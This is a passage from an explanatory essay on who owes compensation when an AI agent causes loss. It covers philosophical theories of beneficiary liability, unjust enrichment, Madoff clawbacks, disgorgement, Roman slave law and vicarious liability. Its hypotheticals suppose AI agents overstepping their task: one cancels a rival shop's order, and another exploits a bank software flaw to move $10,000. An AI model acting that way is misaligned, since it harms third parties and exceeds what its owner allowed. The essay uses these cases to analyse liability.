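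Page himself would use benefit only to adjust how much each state pays. He would first exempt states that are too poor, then divide the costs among the others according to how much they had emitted, and finally adjust each state's share according to how much it had gained. He measures the gain by the value of a region's "produced assets" per person, which in 1994 was $62,000 in North America and $4,000 in South Asia, compared with a global median of $12,000. Under the same steps, the hotel in the roses case would have no share to adjust, because it contributed nothing to the harm.

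These proposals have critics. Page complains that Caney never explains why polluters should have to pay before people who can afford to. According to *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past*, the philosopher Axel Gosseries thinks it is a mistake to tie the duties of living people to the emissions of dead ones, and would rather ask how to share burdens and benefits fairly. The hotel could also use García-Portela's argument about innocent beneficiaries, since it knew even less about the agent than the florist did. The argument would be stronger against making the hotel pay $1,500 than against making it give up $200, because giving up $200 would leave it no worse off than if the shop had kept its order.

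### Taking the good luck with the bad

These arguments all start from the gain that somebody made from a particular loss, whereas the benefit-and-burden principle is based on who normally profits from the activity that led to the loss. The philosophical case for it draws heavily on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that we are responsible for the outcomes of what we do even when we are not at fault. *Book Review Responsibility and Fault by Tony Honore* explains that, in his theory, intervening in the world is enough to make someone responsible for what follows.

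Honoré thought this was fair because of how we treat good luck. If the florist's agent happens to find a bargain, she keeps the profit and may well get a reputation for being shrewd, so she can't say that its bad luck has nothing to do with her. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet, where someone who expects to collect when she wins should also pay when she loses. His deeper reason was that we have to accept the outcomes of our actions as our own to understand ourselves as persons and not just as causes, a point that *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability* (Voyiakis, 2020) mentions in a note.

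Honoré held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he is able, in words that Page quotes, "to choose and to control his conduct in accordance with his choice". Page thinks that people who couldn't reasonably have foreseen a harm seem to fail this condition. If so, the careful florist would not be responsible under Honoré's theory. But the condition could also be about someone's general ability to make decisions and carry them out, which the florist has even when unlucky. The second reading fits the comparison with betting better, because people who lose a bet usually didn't foresee losing it.

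It also matters whether the florist knew she might have to pay. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, notes that people usually justify holding the blameless liable by pointing to social practices such as strict liability. That is hard to do if the practice didn't exist when they acted. A florist who hears about the rule only after the cancellation could fairly complain that nobody told her she was risking $1,500. If she knows the rule beforehand, she can buy insurance or do without the agent.

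Fletcher compares the risks that people impose on each other. He argues that someone has a right to compensation if the risk that injured her was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do nothing to endanger him, so they can recover damages if he crashes into their homes. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks, so neither owes the other anything for an ordinary collision.

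If the rival shop orders its roses by telephone, the florist's agent exposes the shop to a risk that the shop doesn't impose on her. But if the shop also uses a buying agent, the risks are about equal and Fletcher would leave the shop to bear its own loss. His principle would therefore protect fewer businesses as more of them use agents. He also excuses people who could not have known about the risk. In one of his cases, a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young. The court rejected the farm's claim because nobody could have anticipated this. Fletcher treats the decision as excusing unavoidable ignorance, and the careful florist would have the same excuse.

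Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that it is overridden by who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. A helicopter that flies patients out of a remote village shows why the benefits might matter more. The villagers impose no risk on the helicopter but get all the benefit of the flights, so it seems less obvious that the pilot should bear the whole cost of a blameless accident.

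Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, argues against Fletcher that we should care more about sharing the costs of harm fairly than about risk itself, because a risk seldom ruins anyone's life unless it leads to harm. Fletcher had argued that when people impose equal risks on each other, strict liability only replaces the risk of being injured with the risk of having to pay. Keating agrees if the whole loss moves from one person to another. But a large business can often spread the loss among everyone who benefits from the activity, including customers, who pay slightly higher prices. If it can do that and refuses, he thinks it treats the victim unfairly by not paying for the accident, even though it was reasonable to run the risk.

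Keating's argument depends on scale. He draws on the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed in 1897 that accident law had developed around isolated wrongs, while the courts of his day dealt mainly with injuries from railways, factories and similar businesses. Such businesses can predict roughly how many accidents they will have, though not who will be hurt. A single florist can't predict even the number. If she pays the rival shop $1,500 out of her own pocket, the loss only moves from one small shop to another, and by Keating's reasoning that is no fairer than leaving it where it was.

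The principle works better if the florist has insurance, or if the company that sells the agent pays. Suppose 50,000 businesses use the same agent and it causes 200 accidents a year, each costing a stranger $1,500. The company could cover the full $300,000 by charging each business $6 a year. Each business would then pay a small share of the harm from a tool it finds useful, and none would have to pay for a whole wedding.

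### Why the hotel is different

Everyone who would pay that $6 chose to use an agent and expected to gain from it, but the hotel did neither. Keating says his principle assigns liability for "voluntary risk creation", and the hotel created no risk. If the hotel had refused the roses, the wholesaler would have sold them to somebody else and the rival shop would still have lost its order.

Honoré's argument doesn't apply to the hotel either. The hotel had good luck, but it was also exposed to bad luck, since the agent could just as easily have harmed it by cancelling one of its own orders. The florist, by contrast, can profit from her agent while strangers suffer from its mistakes, which is the imbalance the principle is meant to correct.

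Someone who knowingly takes a benefit at another person's expense can owe something for it even if she did nothing wrong. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain had kept his ship tied to a dock during a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court accepted that he had acted reasonably, but it made the ship's owner pay for the $500 of damage the ship did to the dock. Fletcher explains the decision by comparing the risks, but it also matters that the captain chose to save the ship by letting the dock be damaged, whereas nobody at the hotel made a choice like that.

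The four approaches require quite different payments in the careful version of the roses case. The figures for the first approach are based on the assumptions that somebody or something did violate the shop's right, and that the florist's excuse spares her from compensating the shop but not from giving up her gain.

| Approach | The florist | The hotel | If lightning deleted the order |
|---|---|---|---|
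| A right violated without blame | Up to $400 | Up to $200 | Nobody owes anything |
| Butt's extension to blameless losses | Some reason to give up to $400 | Some reason to give up to $200 | Both have the same reasons |
| Caney's rule for blameless emitters | Up to $400 | Nothing | Nobody owes anything as a cause of the loss |
| Benefit and burden | $1,500, preferably through insurance or the price of the agent | Nothing | Nobody owes anything |

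Only the benefit-and-burden principle would compensate the shop in full, and the money would not come from the hotel. The hotel has to pay only if an agent's act can count as a violation of rights, which is doubtful, or if blameless losses create duties, in which case it would also have to pay after a lightning strike. Neither seems a good enough basis for demanding the $200, though it would be decent of the hotel to offer some of it.

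Some people who have no agent may still come to expect gains from other people's agents. Suppose the hotel's manager notices that agents often cancel orders by mistake on Fridays, so she stops booking flowers in advance and waits for the bargains. She can no longer say she was merely lucky. But she does nothing to make the mistakes more likely, so under Keating's principle she would not have to pay for them. She also bears the risk of waiting, because the hotel has no flowers on a Friday when no agent makes a mistake.

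## What must an innocent recipient of wrongful gains give back in law?

If you mistype an account number and send £500 to a stranger, the law normally makes her pay it back, even though she did nothing and nobody wronged you. So courts sometimes take gains away from innocent people without looking for a wrongdoer, and the rival shop might hope they would do the same to the hotel.

Claims against innocent recipients of wrongful gains rest mainly on the law of *unjust enrichment*, which reverses gains that the recipient has no good legal ground to keep. Other rules, some much older, cover property that a thief, fraudster or dishonest trustee has passed to someone else.

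### The four questions

*Claims Against Third-Party Recipients of Trust Property* (Salmons, 2017) explains that in English law a claimant must show that the defendant gained, that the gain came at the claimant's expense, and that it was unjust for a reason the courts recognise. The £500 transfer clearly meets all three requirements, because the stranger is £500 richer, the money came out of your account, and your mistake is a recognised reason for returning it. Her honesty doesn't matter at this stage, so lawyers class the claim as strict liability. The court then asks whether she has a defence.

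"Unjust" has a narrower meaning here than in philosophy. A judge doesn't ask whether it would be fairer overall for you to have the money. Your mistake would still be a ground for getting it back even if you were a millionaire and the stranger was behind on her rent.

The hotel would probably win on the second question. It saved $200 because the rival shop lost its order, but the shop never owned or held that $200. In 1908 the Scottish judge Lord Dunedin illustrated this kind of benefit with a man who heats his house and whose neighbour gets some of the warmth. He thought it absurd that the man could bill his neighbour for a share of the coal. The UK Supreme Court took a similar line in *Investment Trust Companies v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2017), holding that a merely incidental benefit is not enough.

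Philosophers found the hotel hard to classify because they disagreed about what the shop had a claim to. Under the law's fairly blunt rule, the shop had a claim only to its own property and to whatever others had promised it, which did not include the hotel's savings.

### Claiming a thing and claiming its value

Suppose an employee steals $10,000 from a bakery and gives it to his sister Mei, who thinks it is a birthday present. She spends $6,000 on a painting, which is now worth $9,000, and $4,000 on a holiday she would not otherwise have taken.

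The bakery could claim the painting itself, because courts let an owner follow the value of stolen money into whatever the recipient bought with it, a process called *tracing*. It could instead claim $10,000, though the holiday might reduce that to $6,000. The painting is the better choice here, but the bakery would do better to claim the money if the painting had turned out to be worthless.

A claim to a thing has other advantages. As Salmons notes, it works even if the recipient is insolvent, so the bakery could take the painting before Mei's other creditors got anything. The bakery could also follow the painting if Mei gave it to a friend. But the claim fails if nothing is left to claim, as when the recipient spent the $4,000 on a holiday that is now over.

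The bakery would also lose the painting if Mei sold it to a collector who paid for it and knew nothing about the theft. This rule of *good-faith purchase* protects ordinary trade, since people would hesitate to buy things if a stranger might claim them years later. The bakery could still claim the cash that Mei received from the collector. The rule gives less protection to people who buy the stolen object itself. If a thief sells John's car to Susan, English law will usually make her give it back, even though she paid for it.

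Claims to specific property can be hard on innocent people. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a man named Murphy held money for people buying plots of land in Portugal. He used £20,440 of it to pay the last two of five annual premiums on his life insurance, and later killed himself. The policy paid £1 million, due to his children. They knew nothing about the theft, and the policy would apparently have paid the same without those two premiums. By three votes to two, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave 40% of the money to the buyers because their money had paid 40% of the premiums.

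If Murphy had not taken the buyers' money, his children would apparently have received the whole £1 million, so the ruling left them about £400,000 worse off than if he had wronged no one. Butt's version of the beneficiary pays principle would not allow that. The majority thought such comparisons were irrelevant because the buyers were only asking for property that was already theirs. Salmons points out that, for the same reason, a recipient who faces a claim to a thing cannot ask the court to reduce the claim because she has changed her plans.

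### Charities, a casino and two households

Caleb Diplock, a wealthy Englishman, died in 1936 and left most of his estate to whichever "charitable or benevolent" causes his executors chose. They shared out about £203,000 among 139 charities. His relatives then challenged the will. In 1944 the House of Lords ruled that the word "or" made the gift too vague to be valid, because a benevolent cause is not necessarily charitable in law, so the money should have gone to the relatives.

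The charities had done nothing wrong, and many had already spent the money. The relatives settled with the executors and sued the charities for the rest. In *Re Diplock* (1948), the Court of Appeal held that the charities had to repay what they had received, and the House of Lords agreed in 1951. The relatives first had to recover what they could from the executors, who had made the mistake. Butt recommends the same order of recovery.

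The charities could not defend themselves by showing that they had spent the money in good faith. Salmons reports that recipients of mistaken payments from an estate still don't have that defence. He thinks the personal claim against the charities makes sense as a claim for unjust enrichment, but that the court was wrong to let the relatives claim particular assets, because executors do not generally owe the people named in a will a duty to preserve specific property for them.

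The House of Lords treated a casino more leniently in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). Norman Cass, a partner in the London law firm Lipkin Gorman, stole money from its client account and gambled it away at the Playboy Club, which did not know the money was stolen. The firm sued the company that owned the club. The club argued that it had earned the money by letting Cass play, but gambling contracts had no legal force at the time, so legally it had given nothing in return. Britain has since made such contracts enforceable, and a casino might well win on this point today.

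Cass had won some of his bets, and the club had paid him. The judges decided it would be unfair to make the club repay all the stolen money he had staked, so the club owed only about £155,000, its net winnings from the firm's money. Their decision was the first in English law to recognise a general defence of *change of position*, which reduces what innocent recipients must return by what they have spent or lost in good faith because they received the gain.

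Lord Templeman, one of the judges, gave two examples. If someone receives £20,000 of stolen money as a gift and buys a car she would not otherwise have bought, she owes only what the car is worth second-hand when the victim asks for the money. If she instead spends it all on a trip round the world that she would not otherwise have taken, she owes nothing. The defence does not cover money spent on things the recipient would have bought anyway. If she uses the gift to pay her usual rent, she still has £20,000 of her own money that she would otherwise have spent.

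Barry and Wiens thought that the owner of the new driveway still owed something after her holiday, so they would probably think that Lord Templeman was a little too generous to his traveller. They might say she should pay whatever the trip was worth to her. Judges would find that figure hard to establish, and most people would be tempted to understate it.

Australian courts reached a similar position by different reasoning. In *Black v S Freedman & Co* (1910), an employee stole money from his employer and put some of it in his wife's bank account. The High Court of Australia held that a thief holds stolen money on *trust* for its owner, meaning that he holds it for the owner's benefit, and that he can't escape the trust by giving the money away. Justice O'Connor added that a recipient could keep the money only if she had given something in return for it, honestly and without knowing of the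 theft. She could not keep a gift, even if she knew nothing about the theft.

If the employee's wife knew nothing, she was what lawyers call an *innocent volunteer*, someone who receives property without paying for it and without knowing that it came from a wrong. But the ruling left open what such a person owes after she has spent the money. The New South Wales Court of Appeal dealt with this in *Heperu v Belle* (2009), in which a fraudster had paid investors' money into an account belonging to his partner, Ms Belle. The court held that an innocent volunteer is liable for what she still has when she finds out where the money came from, including anything she bought with it, but does not have to replace what had already gone.

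This is quite close to Butt's view that an innocent beneficiary becomes answerable once she learns the truth. In Australian law, a letter telling Ms Belle about the fraud would have had much the same effect. It would have fixed the amount she owed, and anything she spent afterwards would not have reduced it.

### People who should have known

Under the English doctrine of *knowing receipt*, a recipient of trust property can be liable for its full value, even if she has since lost it all. The claimant has to show that the recipient received the property for her own benefit and knew enough about the breach of trust behind it.

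Judges have disagreed for decades about how much a recipient must know to be liable. Salmons describes some cases that required only that the recipient should have realised the truth, and others that required something close to dishonesty. The Court of Appeal tried to settle the question in *BCCI v Akindele* (2000). In 1985 Chief Akindele, a Nigerian businessman, had paid $10 million to a company linked to the bank BCCI, under an agreement guaranteeing him a return of 15% a year. He received $16.679 million in 1988. The agreement turned out to be part of a scheme by BCCI's managers to hide the bank's losses. After BCCI collapsed, its liquidators sued him for his $6.679 million profit.

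The court let Akindele keep the money, though a return of 15% might have made a cautious investor suspicious. It asked whether his knowledge made it *unconscionable* for him to keep it, and found that he had no particular reason in 1985 to doubt the bank's honesty. The test is flexible, but it gives future recipients little guidance on whether they can keep what they receive.

Knowledge isn't always enough to make a recipient liable either. In *Byers v Saudi National Bank* (2023), a businessman held shares in Saudi banks, worth about $318 million, on trust for a company. He transferred them to another bank to pay off his own debts. The case reached the UK Supreme Court on the assumption that this bank knew about the trust. But under Saudi law the transfer had ended the company's rights in the shares, so the court held that there could be no claim for knowing receipt.

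Some judges and scholars would prefer to hold every recipient strictly liable, as recipients of mistaken payments are, and to let innocent ones rely on the defence of change of position. Suppose a trustee embezzles $10,000 and gives it to his daughter, who innocently uses it to pay a year's rent. Nothing is left to trace, and she did not know enough to be liable for knowing receipt. But in an unjust enrichment claim she would have to repay the $10,000, because she still has the same amount of her own money that she would otherwise have spent on rent.

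In *Akindele*, Lord Justice Nourse rejected this approach because he thought it commercially unworkable to make a recipient defend herself as soon as somebody proved that a company had misused its own funds. The Court of Appeal nevertheless suggested in *Relfo v Varsani* (2014) that claimants could bring both kinds of claim. Salmons thinks this was a mistake. He points out that the suggestion was unnecessary, because the recipient had known about the wrong, and that the court didn't mention the controversy.

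Many opponents of strict liability say that people need to feel secure in what they receive. Salmons thinks this is not enough by itself, since it would also count against returning a mistaken payment. He argues that claims over trust property serve a different purpose from claims in unjust enrichment. The trustee had a duty to preserve particular property, and the law should restore that property. According to *Claims Against Third-Party Recipients of Trust Property*, unjust enrichment restores only value because it rests on "weaker" reasons, as when someone chose to make a payment but was mistaken. Salmons also thinks that a claim in unjust enrichment would burden innocent recipients unnecessarily, because the dishonest trustee already has to make good whatever they have spent.

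That last point is the weakest. A trustee who has fled or gone bankrupt will repay nothing, and that is when people seek repayment from the recipient. As long as the daughter still has the savings, repaying the $10,000 will leave her no worse off than if her father had been honest, though she will find it unpleasant to give back what she thought was a gift.

### Defendants accused of nothing

In the United States, public agencies can also pursue innocent recipients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, can sue someone as a *relief defendant* to recover the money it believes she holds, without accusing her of wrongdoing.

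One of the leading cases is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Cherif* (1991), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals. Danny Cherif lost his job at a Chicago bank in 1987 but kept his magnetic pass, which stayed active because of a forged memo saying he still worked there part-time. For over a year he entered the building at night and at weekends, read confidential files about planned takeovers and bought shares in the companies involved. He made $93,000 in his own account and $154,000 in one he had opened in the name of Khaled Sanchou, his cousin by marriage, who lived in Tunisia. The SEC sued both men, and the trial court froze about $250,000 in Sanchou's accounts.

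Other courts took their rule from a footnote in the case, which *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Egan* quotes. A court can recover money from someone who did nothing wrong if she "possesses illegally obtained profits but has no legitimate claim to them". In *CFTC v. Kimberlynn Creek Ranch* (2002), a suit by the agency that regulates futures trading, the Fourth Circuit said that wages for real work would give her a legitimate claim. An employee of a fraudulent company can therefore keep her salary, but she has to do more than assert that she earned it.

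A recipient's claim can also rest on having given something other than money in return, as the First Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sanchez-Diaz Monge* (2023) shows. Yolanda Sanchez-Diaz divorced her husband in 2009. In a later agreement, she took full custody of their son, and he promised higher child support and a new car every three years. In 2017 he bought her a BMW for $134,500 with what the SEC said were the proceeds of a fraud. The SEC did not suggest that she had known about the fraud, but it argued that the car was a gift. The trial court ordered her to pay $169,804, including interest. The First Circuit reversed the order because she had given something valuable in return by looking after their son full-time.

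The court also held that what a recipient gives doesn't have to be worth as much as what she gets. It only has to be more than a token, so that the transfer isn't really a gift. This rule would protect the hotel completely, because it paid real money for its roses and no judge would ask whether it had paid $200 too little.

Investors who bought certificates of deposit from the fraudulent Stanford International Bank also won under this test, although the payments they received came from the fraud. The Fifth Circuit held that the official recovering the bank's assets could not pursue them as relief defendants because he had not shown that they lacked a legitimate claim to the proceeds of their certificates. Investors with the New York financier Bernard Madoff fared worse because the official who sued them relied on bankruptcy law instead.

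### Madoff's fortunate customers

For many years, Madoff told his customers he was investing their money, but he was running a *Ponzi scheme*, in which the organiser pays existing investors with money from new ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, some customers had withdrawn nothing and lost everything they had deposited. Others had withdrawn more than they had deposited. The extra was other customers' money, though they thought it was profit.

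Irving Picard, the trustee in charge of what remained of Madoff's firm, ignored the account statements and counted only the cash customers deposited and withdrew. A customer who deposited $500,000 and withdrew $200,000 would have a claim for $300,000, whatever her last statement said. One who deposited $500,000 and withdrew $700,000 would have $200,000 of what the courts call fictitious profits. Picard filed more than a thousand lawsuits to recover such profits, according to the Madoff Trustee (2025).

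American bankruptcy law lets someone who received money honestly and "for value" keep it, up to the value she gave. In the Second Circuit's *In re Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* (2020), the court held that customers whose honesty nobody disputed could keep withdrawals up to the amount they had deposited, but not the profits that Madoff had invented. It rejected their argument that they had given value for those profits because Madoff's firm owed them the sums on their statements.

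The trustee can recover only payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy. If the second customer withdrew $660,000 before December 2006 and $40,000 after that, she would have to return the $40,000 and could keep the other $160,000 of fictitious profits. Other provisions would have let Picard reach further back, but Courthouse News reported that the Second Circuit had already ruled that many of the older payments were protected because they counted as securities transactions.

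The rules are strict within those two years. A recipient who gave value has a defence, but one who innocently spent the money does not. In 2022 the Second Circuit upheld a judgment for $2,925,000 against a group of honest investors, as Bloomberg Law's *Madoff Victims Can Get $3 Million From Other Ex-Customers* (2022) reported. Some customers also had to pay interest. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) calculated that interest at 4% over roughly 12 years of litigation would add almost 50% to the bill. A customer who had to pay it could end up worse off than if she had never invested with Madoff, although she had the use of the money during those years.

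By 21 August 2026, Picard had recovered or reached agreements to recover about $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026). Not all of this money came from innocent people. The total includes an agreement for $860 million with two funds that had channelled their clients' money to Madoff, and about $543 million from agreements with the bank JPMorgan Chase. When the total stood at $13.3 billion, Fortune (2018) reported that most of the cash had come from suing customers who withdrew more than they deposited, but Picard accused some of those customers of acting in bad faith.

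Madoff's victims have recovered an unusually large share of their losses for a fraud of this kind. The Madoff Trustee reported in the *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026) that customers had received more than $15.377 billion by the end of March, including advances from a fund that the securities industry pays for. Customers with accepted claims of up to about $1.824 million had recovered them in full, while those with larger claims had received nearly 73%. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a separate fund, which the Justice Department set up for a wider group of victims, was due to close after covering an average of 93.71% of their proven losses.

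Picard put the money from fortunate customers in a common fund rather than matching each customer with the people whose deposits had paid her. Everyone with an accepted claim received the same percentage of their claim. This avoids the unfairness in Unterreiner's example of the embezzler who spent one victim's money on wine. It also partly answers why a beneficiary should repay one victim and not another. She repays the fund, which shares the money among victims of the same fraud but gives nothing to victims of other frauds.

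The recovery was also expensive. By March 2026 the industry's fund had advanced about $2.8 billion for lawyers and other administrative costs, or roughly 18 cents for every dollar recovered. That may be reasonable when thousands of people have lost billions of dollars, but nobody would set up a similar process for the rival shop.

### Gains without a matching loss

Butt would never make a beneficiary pay more than the victim lost, but American courts don't apply that limit to wrongdoers. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the SEC can make an offender give up his profits without proving that any investor lost money.

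Ongkaruck Sripetch took part in frauds involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of the frauds, he and others bought shares, talked up the price and then sold. A court ordered him to repay more than $3 million, including interest, according to *Supreme Court upholds broad reading of SEC authority to recoup ill-gotten gains* (Sherman, 2026). Sripetch argued that the SEC had to show that his investors had lost money. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed, reasoning that disgorgement depends on what the defendant gained after deducting his costs.

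Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, drew on old disputes between neighbours. A Kentucky man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, although about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not get into the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits. In Virginia, a coal company had permission to carry coal from one piece of land by rail across another owner's property, but it also used the railway for coal from elsewhere. The owner admitted that this had done him almost no harm, but he still received $500 as a fair price for the company's benefit.

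These cases give some support to Bazargan-Forward's idea that people can owe for a service they forced out of someone, even if that person lost nothing. They also show that the law can treat a saving as a gain, as with the money the coal company saved by not paying for permission. But neither the company nor the man with the cave was a mere beneficiary like the man by the river. The company crossed the land itself, and the man showed tourists around the cave himself.

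The Supreme Court left several questions open, including whether the government may ever keep the money if it can't practicably return it to investors. A Florida broker has since asked the justices to take another case about how the SEC must identify victims, according to Law360's *Justices Asked To Again Tackle SEC Disgorgement*. The answers could matter to relief defendants, because someone who innocently holds the proceeds of a fraud has more reason to complain if the money goes to the Treasury than if it goes to the fraud's victims.

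### When an AI agent moves the money

A claimant can use any of these rules against an innocent person only if she can identify money or property that reached that person from a source the law recognises as the claimant's, or from somebody's fraud. The rules will seldom apply to someone who merely saved money or was lucky. Lena, who got the cheap flat after an agent deleted another applicant, saved $300 a month, but that money was already hers. The woman who moved up the pilates queue received only a better chance of getting into a class. An innocent recipient also usually has to pay back no more than she received, plus interest, whereas an employer may owe far more than it gained from an employee's work.

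The case is different when an agent moves actual money. Suppose someone's agent finds a flaw in a bank's software while paying bills and sends $10,000 from the bakery's account to a stranger named Tom. A philosopher who relies on the beneficiary pays principle has to ask whether anybody wronged the bakery, but a court might not need to. The bakery never agreed to the payment, and many legal scholars think that lack of consent should be enough to make a gain unjust. On that view, Tom would have to return the money even if the agent's owner had been careful and nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

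The bakery might find it harder to claim a particular thing Tom had bought with the money. The Australian rule begins with a thief who holds stolen money on trust, and Salmons's account begins with a trustee who breaks a duty. An AI agent can't be either, because it is not a legal person. Once Tom learns where the money came from, the bakery could argue that he holds whatever is left on trust for it. Salmons thinks a duty to preserve property arises only when someone knows he is holding it for another person, and by then Tom would know. If he went bankrupt before he found out, the bakery might have no priority over his other creditors.

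The bakery's own agent might also send the money to Tom by mistake. It is not clear whose mistake that would be, since the owner may have been asleep and the law does not treat software as having beliefs. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a currency exchange had led computer programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the programmers had known and believed when they wrote the programs, and held that the trades were binding. On that approach, the bakery could argue that it had set up its agent to pay suppliers and that nobody there had meant to pay Tom.

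If there is a claim against Tom, what he owes will depend largely on when he hears about it. If he has already spent $4,000 on a holiday he would not otherwise have taken, an English court would probably let him return only $6,000 of the $10,000. If he books the holiday after the bank writes to him, he will owe the full amount. A victim of an AI agent should therefore contact the recipient as soon as possible, and banks could help by passing on a message even when they can't reveal the recipient's name.

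Tom could keep all of the money if he were instead a plumber who had just repaired the agent owner's bathroom for $10,000. He would have received the same money from the same account, but as payment of a real debt and with no reason to be suspicious. The bakery would have to pursue the owner, because its money had paid the owner's bill.

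## When does the law make those who profit from an activity pay for the harm it does?

Suppose the florist's shop assistant, rather than an AI agent, had wrongfully cancelled the rival shop's order to get her the 500 roses. A court would probably make the florist pay the whole $1,500, although she made only $400 and did nothing wrong herself. Several legal rules also make people pay for harm because it came from an activity carried on for their benefit. But most of these rules require the person to have some control over the activity, and many people who benefit from an activity have none.

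### Masters and their slaves' debts

In ancient Rome, slaves bought stock, borrowed money, and managed shops and ships for their masters. A slave could not own property and nobody could sue him, so a merchant who sold him wine on credit needed a claim against the master. Magistrates gradually created several such claims. What the master owed depended on how involved he was in the deal.

| The master's part | What the master owed |
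|---|---|
| He told the slave to make the deal | The whole debt |
| He put the slave in charge of a shop or ship | The whole of any debt that went with the job |
| He knew the slave was trading with a fund he had given him | A fair division of the trading assets, in which the master ranked equally with the other creditors |
| He knew nothing about the deal | No more than the fund contained, plus whatever the master had gained |

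The fund, called the *peculium*, legally belonged to the master, but the slave managed it as if it were his own. If the master knew nothing about a debt, he could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. The creditor could then claim only what was left in the fund, plus anything from the deal that had gone to the master's benefit. Roman lawyers called this second claim *de in rem verso*. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook, gives an example in which a slave borrows ten gold pieces, uses five to pay one of his master's creditors and spends the other five. The master owes the first five in full, because they settled his own debt, and the other five only as far as the fund can cover them.

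This was the closest Roman law came to making a master pay simply because he had benefited. Only the slave's master could be made to pay, and no more than he had gained. French judges later went further. In 1892 France's highest civil court heard the case of a merchant who had sold fertiliser to a tenant farmer and was never paid. The landowner had taken over the growing crops when the tenancy ended, so the court let the merchant claim from the landowner, even though the two had never dealt with each other. French courts have since narrowed the rule, partly by requiring claimants to show that they have no other remedy.

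In Roman law, if a slave stole something or damaged someone's property, a master who knew nothing about it could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim (*noxal surrender*). The jurist Gaius thought it would be unfair for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the master more than the slave was worth. A master who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it had to pay in full. If the master sold the slave before the victim sued, the victim had to sue the new owner, who was liable simply for owning the slave, even though he might have had no control over the slave at the time and gained nothing from the wrong.

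Several legal scholars have used the financial parts of these rules as a model for artificial agents. Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) compares software agents to Roman slaves, who could make binding deals for a master without being legal persons. Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013) discusses a "digital peculium", a sum set aside to cover a machine's obligations. People who deal with the machine would know that money was available to pay them, and its owner would know the most she could lose.

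A digital peculium would work better for contracts than for accidents. A Roman wine merchant could ask about a slave's fund before giving the slave credit, and refuse if the fund was too small. The rival shop never chose to deal with the florist's agent. If the florist had put $100 in the agent's account, the shop would get $100 and still be $1,400 short. A lawmaker could fix this by requiring a larger fund or insurance, but the amount would then depend on the harm that agents are likely to do rather than on what the owner chose to risk.

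Noxal surrender would help even less, because a slave was worth a lot of money, whereas the florist could hand over her copy of the agent and install another the same afternoon. Giving up the thing that did the harm has not always helped the victim, either. Alexander and colleagues mention the medieval *deodand*, under which the law treated an object or animal that caused harm somewhat like a person. In England, the owner of an object that had killed someone forfeited it or its value, but the money normally went to the Crown.

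### Why employers pay for what employees do

Modern employers don't have the choice that Roman masters had. Under *vicarious liability*, one person is liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay for the whole injury, even if the employer trained him well and checked his driving record.

Judges have given various reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees do. In the Christian Brothers case of 2012, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether a Catholic institute was liable for members who had sexually abused boys at a residential school where they taught. Lord Phillips listed five reasons that usually make it fair for an employer to pay: the employer is more likely to have money or insurance, the employee was acting on the employer's behalf, the work was probably part of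 the employer's business, the employer created the risk by giving the employee that work, and the employer had some control over the employee. The Christian Brothers were unpaid and had taken vows instead of signing a contract, but the court held that their relationship with the institute was close enough to employment, and that the institute was liable.

The court later gave less weight to the employer's wealth and its control over the worker. In a 2016 case, a prisoner working in a prison kitchen carelessly dropped a bag of rice on a woman's back. Lord Reed held the prison service liable, but thought those two factors explained little about why. The next year he said the most influential idea in modern times was that an enterprise should bear the cost of harm wrongfully done by people whose activities it benefits from. The UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's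 Witnesses v BXB* (2023) treats this as the "core idea" behind vicarious liability, though it acknowledges that judges and academics have hotly debated the question for years.

This is close to the benefit-and-burden principle, but "benefit" has an unusual meaning here. The prison service benefited because the prisoner was doing work it needed, even though it gained nothing from the dropped rice and a prison doesn't make profits. A local council likewise benefited from foster parents who looked after children in its care, and in 2017 the court held it liable because some of them had abused a child. So an organisation can benefit in this sense from an activity that costs it money. The hotel that bought the cheap roses did not benefit in this sense, because nobody was doing the hotel's work when the agent cancelled the order.

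Benefit in this sense is still not enough to make someone liable. Barclays Bank sent job applicants, many of them teenagers, to a doctor for medical examinations, and they alleged that he sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and gave the doctor a form to fill in. It benefited from his work, but the court held in 2020 that it was not liable, because he was an independent contractor with a business of his own. On the same day, the court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published its employees' payroll data. He was an employee, but he did it to take revenge on the company.

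These decisions rest on two tests. The wrongdoer's relationship with the defendant must be employment or something like it, and the wrong must be closely connected with work the wrongdoer had authority to do. Control matters again in the first test, where judges may ask how far the defendant controlled the work. In *BXB*, an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses had raped a member of his congregation at his home in 1990, and the trial judge awarded her £62,000 against the organisation. The UK Supreme Court agreed that the elder's unpaid role was like employment, but unanimously held that the organisation was not liable for the rape. It thought that in most cases judges can apply the two tests without going back to the policy behind them.

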